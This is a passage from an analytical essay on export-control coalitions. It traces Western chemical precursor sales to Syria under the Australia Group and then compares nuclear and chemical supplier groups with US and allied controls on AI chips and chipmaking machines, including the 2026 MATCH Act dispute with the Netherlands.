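Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in the autumn of 2013, after a sarin attack had killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. Syria had therefore built up a large arsenal during the Australia Group's first three decades despite having a modest chemical industry, and companies in member countries had supplied some of what it needed.

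The clearest official admission came in July 2014, when William Hague, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament that British companies had made several shipments of precursors to Syria between 1983 and 1986, each of several hundred tonnes. He thought Syria had probably used them in its weapons programme. Britain did not control exports of those chemicals at the time, but does now. Some of the shipments came after the Brussels meeting of June 1985, at which the Australia Group's members agreed only to explore better controls.

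Syria had refused to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, and by the 2000s Western governments openly suspected it of having chemical weapons, but Australia Group members still licensed some chemical sales to it. Britain issued five licences for sodium fluoride between 2004 and 2010. The German government disclosed in 2013 that it had approved the export of 137 tonnes of dual-use chemicals between 2002 and 2006, and said it had no sign that Syria had used them for anything but civilian purposes. No public evidence contradicts that, so these sales do not prove that licensing failed.

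The British licences of January 2012 are harder to defend. Syria's government had been fighting an uprising for ten months when Britain's business department approved exports of sodium fluoride and potassium fluoride to Syria. Officials found the stated use, finishing aluminium for window frames and showers, credible. The government revoked the licences in July 2012 because of new European Union sanctions, and Vince Cable, the business secretary, told a parliamentary committee in 2013 that the company had not shipped the chemicals. The sanctions and a chance delay in the sale prevented exports that the Australia Group's case-by-case assessment had allowed.

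A condition of supply like the Nuclear Suppliers Group's could have barred sales of listed chemicals to the few countries outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria was one of them, so such a rule would have prohibited the sale.

The Belgian case shows a different weakness. The Australia Group's precursor list does not include isopropanol, a common solvent that can also serve as an ingredient of sarin. Three Flemish companies sent isopropanol to Syria between 2014 and 2016 without the licences required by the EU's sanctions on Syria, which bound only some of the group's members. Customs officers let a long series of shipments through before anyone objected. Belgian customs then took the companies to court, and an Antwerp criminal court convicted them in February 2019. Nobody has shown publicly that the solvent went into weapons, although international investigators found that Syrian forces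 used sarin again in April 2017.

### Cost, displacement and prevention

Buyers refused by one supplier often turn to another, and this is easier to document than prevention. *Beyond Nonproliferation* (Ellis 2001) found that the traditional tools of non-proliferation had little effect on exports from three "secondary" suppliers of weapons technology: Russia, China and North Korea. At most, these tools slowed programmes, made them more expensive or attached a stigma to them. Russia already belonged to the NSG, so some of these exports came from a member country.

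Statistical work has settled little. Starks, in *Investigating 21st Century Proliferation Pathways*, mapped known illicit transfers of dual-use technology as networks and tested which country characteristics made a link more likely. Countries that were close together or more open to the world economy were more often involved. There was mixed evidence that countries in more supplier groups were more likely to receive illicit transfers. Membership need not be the cause. Members have busier ports and more high-technology companies for a front company to hide among. Their customs services may also catch more illicit transfers, and a dataset of known cases can't show whether a country has more smuggling or detects more of it.

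The research Brockmann cites on trade in advanced technology is about what a country gains by adopting controls, not whether those controls slowed a weapons programme elsewhere.

Suppliers may have done more to prevent weapons programmes by selling than by refusing to sell. Recent studies tend to find that nuclear assistance makes a country more likely to pursue weapons, but *Supply to Deny* argues that they overlook how supply has strengthened non-proliferation. A customer that accepts inspections in return for a reactor gives up some freedom to build a bomb, and counting refused licences would miss this effect. The argument applies much better to the NSG, whose members attach safeguards to their sales, than to the Australia Group, which has no inspection system.

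Nuclear programmes are also better documented than chemical or biological ones. IAEA inspectors have reconstructed what Iraq, Libya and Iran bought and from whom, and Kemp was able to compare twenty centrifuge programmes. Nobody has published a comparable history of chemical programmes, and the biological record is poorer still. Iraq bought cultures and growth media abroad in the 1980s, before the Australia Group controlled biological goods, but no later programme is documented well enough for comparison. The group's biological controls could therefore have achieved a great deal or almost nothing.

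Better evidence may already exist for chemical weapons. Syria's declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons are confidential, but since the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new authorities have let the organisation's inspectors visit former weapons sites and collect documents. Purchase records from before and after 1985 would show whether the programme paid more, waited longer or changed suppliers once the Australia Group's members began to refuse its orders.

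## Coalitions that control AI chips, compared with the two groups

Export controls seem to have slowed nuclear programmes most when buyers had few other suppliers. Buyers of advanced AI chips have fewer alternatives than buyers of most goods on either group's lists, because a handful of companies make the chips and the machines used to produce them. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan all restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, and the United States also restricts the chips. They do this without a supplier group, so each government writes its own rules and decides how strictly to apply them. In December 2026, Congress was considering a bill to force the allies to align their controls with those of the United States.

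### Who controls the supply chain

Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design most of the AI chips sold outside China. They rely on foundries, factories that make chips to other companies' designs, to manufacture them. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. The chips also need stacks of very fast memory, which two South Korean companies and one American company supply.

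Foundries and memory makers depend in turn on a few toolmakers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. It is also the leading maker of the older deep ultraviolet machines that Chinese factories use. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) names two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, among ASML's key suppliers.

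| Stage | Leading companies | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD | United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung | Taiwan, South Korea |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Lithography | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |

All these governments except Taiwan's belong to both the NSG and the Australia Group. Taiwan belongs to no supplier group because most states do not recognise it, so a chip group organised like the existing ones would have trouble admitting it, even though the most important foundry is Taiwanese.

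### American controls from 2022 to 2025

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of advanced chips, equipment for making them and items for supercomputers. Mariani writes in *Export Controls Beyond Security* that Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands made parallel commitments in January 2023. Japanese and Dutch controls on chipmaking machines took effect in the second half of that year. American toolmakers therefore gave up some Chinese sales for at least nine months before their foreign rivals had to.

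Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself is in Singapore or Malaysia. Without this requirement, a Chinese company could still order chips through a subsidiary elsewhere. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, the requirement has stayed in effect through later policy changes.

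In its last week in office, the Biden administration extended licensing to most of the world through its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule covered chips and model weights, the learned numbers in a trained AI model. Mariani describes three tiers of countries, with caps for about 120 of them and an embargo on 25. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Days before that deadline, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. A year later, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) still described a "non-enforcement policy" for the rule's destination-based licence requirements, so companies were relying on a promise not to enforce them.

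### Selling to China again

Officials then loosened the controls on China itself. On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of denial for exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China. Officials now review each application on its merits.

A chip qualifies if its "total processing performance" is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The performance score is the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. AMD's MI325X falls just under both limits. It can do about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 20,900, and its memory bandwidth is 6,000 gigabytes a second. The rule names the MI325X as an example, so officials probably drew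 the limits around products already on sale.

The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers. Its total shipments of a product to China cannot exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must check the chips' performance, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use them remotely. Apart from the screening requirement, these terms mostly protect American supply, whereas the NSG's conditions concern what the buyer will do with the goods.

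Oddly, under the rule a Chinese company could get case-by-case review for chips going to a data centre in China, but faced a presumption of denial for the same chips going to one in Malaysia.

Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad without importing a chip. On 16 November 2026 the bureau issued an interim rule to stop them getting round existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries", as quoted in CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for five more countries. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), quoting the Wall Street Journal, names them as Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil.

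News reports disagree about when the rule took effect. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives the date as 19 November, citing the bureau, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports a 90-day delay.

### The MATCH Act

The Netherlands and Japan stopped selling China some advanced chipmaking machines but still let their companies service machines already there. American toolmakers are not allowed to do this in China's advanced factories. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls this a major gap, because lithography and etching machines need constant maintenance and ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff in the factories. Some experts it cites think the machines would stop working within a year without servicing.

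Representatives introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, on 2 April 2026 to close the gap (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), and senators introduced their version on 13 April (U.S. Senate, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the House bill 36 to 8 on 22 April, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the legislation.

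The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), prepared for that committee meeting, would work in four steps:

1. Within 90 days, American officials identify "key chokepoint" equipment, and the factories making advanced chips in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries of concern.
2. Diplomats ask allied suppliers to control that equipment for the whole of each such country, to presume denial for sales to the listed factories, and to require licences for servicing machines there.
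3. Within 240 days, officials either certify that the allies have complied or name those that have not. They can extend this deadline once, by up to 60 days.
4. The United States applies its own controls to equipment from the countries it has named.

Officials would identify a chokepoint partly by foreign availability, so they would need a way to tell whether any country of concern makes comparable equipment in high volume. The Australia Group likewise considers whether a control would hinder a weapons programme.

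The bill's terms have changed. An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), sought outright denial of both sales and servicing at the listed factories. News reports still give the allies 150 days, as the original bill did. The committee's substitute would expire after five years, so ChinaTalk's description of the controls as "almost immutable" does not fit that version. American Compass says senators put a stronger version into a package of amendments to the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed their own version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

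The Dutch government has tried to get the MATCH Act removed from the US defence bill. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that this was now his "main priority", according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). Four days later, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers. On 2 December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, speaking alongside the French president in Paris, called the Act's restrictions unwise, as reported in The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026). By 4 December he had announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). Congress had not yet voted on the final defence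 bill.

### Comparing the devices

| Device | The two supplier groups | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Control list | Members agree it by consensus | Each government writes its own, usually after the United States |
| Conditions for a sale | Fixed safeguards condition (NSG) or case-by-case (Australia Group) | Case-by-case for H200-class chips, presumed denial for better ones |
| Catch-all | Each government informs its own exporters | American letters, which the bill would extend to foreign companies |
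| No-undercut rule | Yes | No published promise |
| Response to a lax member | Diplomatic protest | American control over the member's exports |

**Performance thresholds** work less well for chips than for laboratory equipment. The October 2022 rule applied to fast chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which exchanged data at 400. The bureau dropped the data-exchange test a year later, and Nvidia then designed the H20, which computed slowly enough to escape the new limits but had very fast memory. A buyer evading the Australia Group's threshold for fermenters has to use several small ones instead. Chip buyers could rely on Nvidia to design products just below the limit, which its engineers could do faster than officials could write a new rule.

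Officials can respond quickly by sending a company a letter. In August 2022, several weeks before the first general rule, the bureau informed Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its best chips to China. It did the same for the H20 in April 2025. In the supplier groups, a government informs an exporter when it suspects a weapons use, whereas the letters to Nvidia covered sales of certain products to a whole country and so worked more like a temporary list entry. Under the House substitute, the bureau would also send "is-informed letters" to the heads of toolmaking companies in allied countries. Neither supplier group lets one member give orders to another member's exporters.

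Undercutting is the main complaint behind the MATCH Act. American companies have to turn down service work that ASML and Tokyo Electron may accept. A no-undercut rule would at least oblige the Dutch and Japanese governments to consult Washington first, but the three governments have published no such promise. The bill would rely on American monitoring instead. If an ally matched the controls and later weakened them, even just through more lenient licensing, officials would have 60 days to reimpose American control. That would be a much stronger check on compliance than either group has. It would also let the United States judge every other supplier's compliance, even while it loosened its own chip controls.

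### Working around Russia in the Wassenaar Arrangement

Chips and chipmaking machines would normally fall to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the supplier group for conventional arms, but Russia has blocked several major additions to its control lists since 2022. Members still discussed controls on semiconductors, quantum computers and additive manufacturing there. SIPRI says governments have since adopted these as national and EU controls, and its yearbook chapter finds that a growing number did so during 2025 because of Russia's veto.

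This resembles the informal opt-out that the G8 countries used in 2009 for the NSG's draft rules on enrichment plants. It lets willing governments act on a text that experts have already examined. But each government chooses its own date and wording, and nobody is responsible for keeping the versions the same when the technology changes. The new entries also don't appear in the arrangement's lists, so outside governments that copy those lists will miss them.

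Some commentators want to replace Wassenaar or continue it without Russia, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one". Mariani sees such proposals as a sign that wide agreement is no longer practical, and reports that Russia has allegedly used the arrangement's information-sharing to gather intelligence. SIPRI draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Because the replacements have failed to gain support, it thinks the existing groups do something that no alternative has managed to do. The national controls on semiconductors support SIPRI on one point, since governments still found the meetings useful for working out what to control, but members could not turn that technical work into a common rule.

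### The argument from precedent

The NSG and the Australia Group might serve as a precedent for chips by an argument like this:

1. Few states can supply the goods.
2. Those states share a view of the danger.
3. Officials can define the goods and trace where they go.
4. Outsiders cannot soon replace them.
5. Those states can therefore restrict the goods jointly, as nuclear and chemical suppliers have done.

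The first premise is true of the machines. If the Netherlands refuses to sell an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, there is no other seller, whereas reactors have had several sellers throughout the NSG's existence. The premise is also true of the most advanced chips when they leave the factory. But computing power has many more suppliers than chips do, because any country with a large data centre can rent out computing power. The American rule of November 2026 extends to Brazil and Indonesia, which make no advanced AI chips. A chip group limited to manufacturers would leave out these countries, but including them would add members with little reason to refuse paying customers.

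The second premise is the weakest. The Australia Group's founders had each imposed chemical controls before they first met in 1985. The Netherlands sees enough danger to restrict ASML's most advanced machines, but it has resisted Washington over how far to go. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, says controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", as Xinhua reported. The United States has also changed its position, going from refusing sales of H200-class chips to considering them within a single administration. Allied governments can reasonably ask why ASML should give up maintenance contracts to slow China's chipmaking while Nvidia may apply to sell China finished chips.

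The earlier two-supplier game changes if the suppliers disagree in this way. Supplier A still puts the harm from a sale at 8, but its ally B puts the harm to itself at only 3. If A refuses to sell, B gets 7 by selling (10 less 3) and nothing by refusing. Even if both sell, B gets 2, so it prefers open competition to joint restraint, and a promise of restraint from A will not change its mind.

A still saves 8 if B refuses, so it could pay B between 7 and 8 to refuse, and both would be better off. Such a bargain exists whenever the two suppliers' combined harm is greater than the value of the order. If B put its own harm at only 1, it would want at least 9, which is more than refusal is worth to A. A could then get B to refuse only by threatening it. Kissinger used inducements in 1975, when he offered France concessions on other trade. The House substitute relies mostly on threats, although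 it requires officials to report on any "additional incentives" that allies might need. According to ChinaTalk, the Senate version puts more emphasis on incentives.

**The third premise** holds for machines better than for chips. ASML's lithography machines are enormous and its engineers visit them constantly, so, as with reactors, the supplier knows where they are and can usually tell what a factory does with them. Chips are more like the common chemicals the Australia Group controls, because traders can resell them in small lots and they look the same whoever uses them. A performance score defines a chip precisely but doesn't show where it will end up.

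Evidence on smuggling is patchy. EconoTimes reported that in November 2026 American lawmakers were examining whether officials had mishandled an investigation into possible diversion involving Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. The investigation does not itself prove that chips reached China. Applied Materials, an equipment maker, agreed in February 2026 to pay $252 million over unlicensed exports to China, a settlement that Mariani describes as the second-largest in the bureau's history. Šefčovič insists that there is "no leakage" through Europe, but he said so while arguing against the MATCH Act.

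Congress is considering whether to make chips easier to trace. A newsletter posted by the Office of Senator Banks (2026) says the proposed Chip Security Act would require businesses to track their AI chips abroad. A related amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would first have officials assess which security mechanisms work and report within 210 days. If tracking proved reliable, a government could check a chip's location after the sale, though not what the buyer was computing. This would be a modest equivalent of the IAEA's inspections.

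Whether **the fourth premise** holds depends on the stage of production. In etching and deposition, Chinese toolmakers are at or near the level needed for advanced chips, according to ChinaTalk, but they could not yet build enough machines to replace those from Japan. They are much further behind in lithography. ChinaTalk suggests that if ASML's machines stopped working, Chinese advanced chipmaking might not recover for some years.

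They might not stop, though. Most of the engineers who service the machines in China are Chinese and could keep working for the factories after ASML left. Spare parts would be harder to replace, but Beijing RSLaser might supply light sources, and unauthorised vendors already copy other components. China can also already make its own AI chips, including Huawei's, on older lithography machines, though these chips are less capable than Nvidia's best and harder to make in quantity. The Chinese government has restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 to protect its domestic industry, which suggests that it would accept worse chips for a while to stop depending on American ones.

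Kemp's objection to nuclear controls, that a refused buyer may learn to make the goods, applies here on a larger scale. *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense'* (Chen, 2026), in the Chinese state-run Global Times, makes the same prediction. The newspaper has an obvious interest in discouraging the bill, but China does have far more engineers and money than Iraq or Libya had. The assumption that a refused buyer cannot make the goods will probably hold for a few years in lithography and is already doubtful for some other tools.

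### The target is a leading rival

Even if all four premises held, chip controls would differ from the two groups' controls in important ways. Like COCOM's, they target particular countries. A country could satisfy the NSG's main condition by accepting full-scope safeguards, but the MATCH Act names China, which could do nothing to qualify for the machines.

The two groups could also cite treaties to justify their controls. Most states have renounced nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so an exporter that refuses a suspicious order can say it is enforcing the buyer's own promise. No treaty forbids China from training a powerful AI model. SIPRI warns that controls aimed at particular states or at strategic advantage could damage the legitimacy of export controls in general, including those on weapons of mass destruction. That damage would be serious, but the evidence for it is limited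 so far, since the UN resolutions that China promoted have barely affected the groups' work.

### One supplier can compel the others

In 1975 Kissinger's advisers thought they had little leverage over French and West German nuclear exports. American leverage over chips is far greater. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over foreign-made items produced with American technology, software or equipment, which include almost all advanced chips and chipmaking machines.

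Washington first applied the rule to chips on a large scale in 2020, when it required licences for foreign-made chips going to Huawei, and later applied it to foundries. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a foundry anywhere needs an American licence to ship chips to certain listed Chinese designers. The House substitute goes further by counting a foreign machine with any controlled American content.

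Compulsion can produce a common rule quickly and without consensus. It can also fail, as it did in 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk argues that the allies have less reason to resist today, because they regarded the pipeline as vital to their energy security, whereas the MATCH Act threatens the profits of particular companies. It adds that the Netherlands and Japan have already quietly accepted American jurisdiction when it is used to stop the smuggling of banned machines.

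The Dutch government's reaction counts against this. Its ministers speak of sovereignty as well as sales, and it told POLITICO that the bill's reach over ASML was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Five other EU governments took the same side within two weeks. These governments might still give way if the bill passed, since ASML needs American components and can't replace them soon. But over time they would have a reason to get American parts designed out of their countries' products, which would weaken the rule that made them comply.

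### A vast market, and a buyer that can hit back

Supplier groups have usually asked their members to give up little trade. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that ASML expects China to account for about 20% of its sales in 2026. ASML's third-quarter sales were a record €11.7 billion, so at that pace its Chinese business would be worth about €9 billion a year. Dutch trade minister Sjoerdsma told parliament that the US bill could leave ASML unable to do business in China. Strong demand for AI chips elsewhere would offset part of the loss, but no Australia Group member has had to consider losing that much trade for one company.

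China can also retaliate. In April 2025 it put export controls on seven categories of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, defence equipment and chipmaking. It added five more in October, then suspended the additions for a year in November. Mariani recounts that the United States responded to this pressure by pausing a rule that would have extended its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. India and Pakistan could complain about the NSG, but they had no way to halt production in its member countries.

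Some suppliers are more exposed to this threat than others. According to SIPRI, China's licensing of minerals has disrupted supply chains and given China detailed information about which companies, including European ones, depend on its products. China could therefore identify the coalition's most exposed member and offer it relief in return for a separate deal. A formal group might help its members resist by promising shared stockpiles or compensation. Neither the NSG nor the Australia Group offers anything like this, because their members have not needed it.

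### Does the coalition need a group of its own?

Supporters of the MATCH Act want binding alignment more than a new forum. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, calls the bill critical to "U.S. and allied dominance in advanced chipmaking". FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) endorses it as a way to close the gap between American and allied controls. Supporters also worry that Chinese companies buy machines for older factories and later move them to advanced ones, which a countrywide rule would prevent. They can fairly say that the United States has asked the Netherlands and Japan to do more since the Biden administration, with limited results.

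SIPRI's researchers would rather have governments return to the existing groups and perhaps bring China further into them. They report that some American observers expect an effort like the MATCH Act to fail unless Washington resumes serious negotiations with its partners, and that the debate has ignored the groups altogether. Their advice is good for goods that could help build weapons of mass destruction, but it offers little to a government that wants to keep China behind in AI, because China would be unlikely to agree to that in a group where it had a veto.

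A smaller arrangement among the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could adopt the two groups' less contentious practices. Its members could agree on one list of controlled machines, notify each other when they refuse an export, and consult before approving a sale that another member has refused. They could also control servicing. The Dutch government objects to Washington dictating its policy, and Šefčovič has offered to "deepen coordination" through dialogue "on an equal footing". The United States would have to give up something in return, probably including its freedom to relax controls on chip sales to China without asking the governments whose toolmakers had lost business there.
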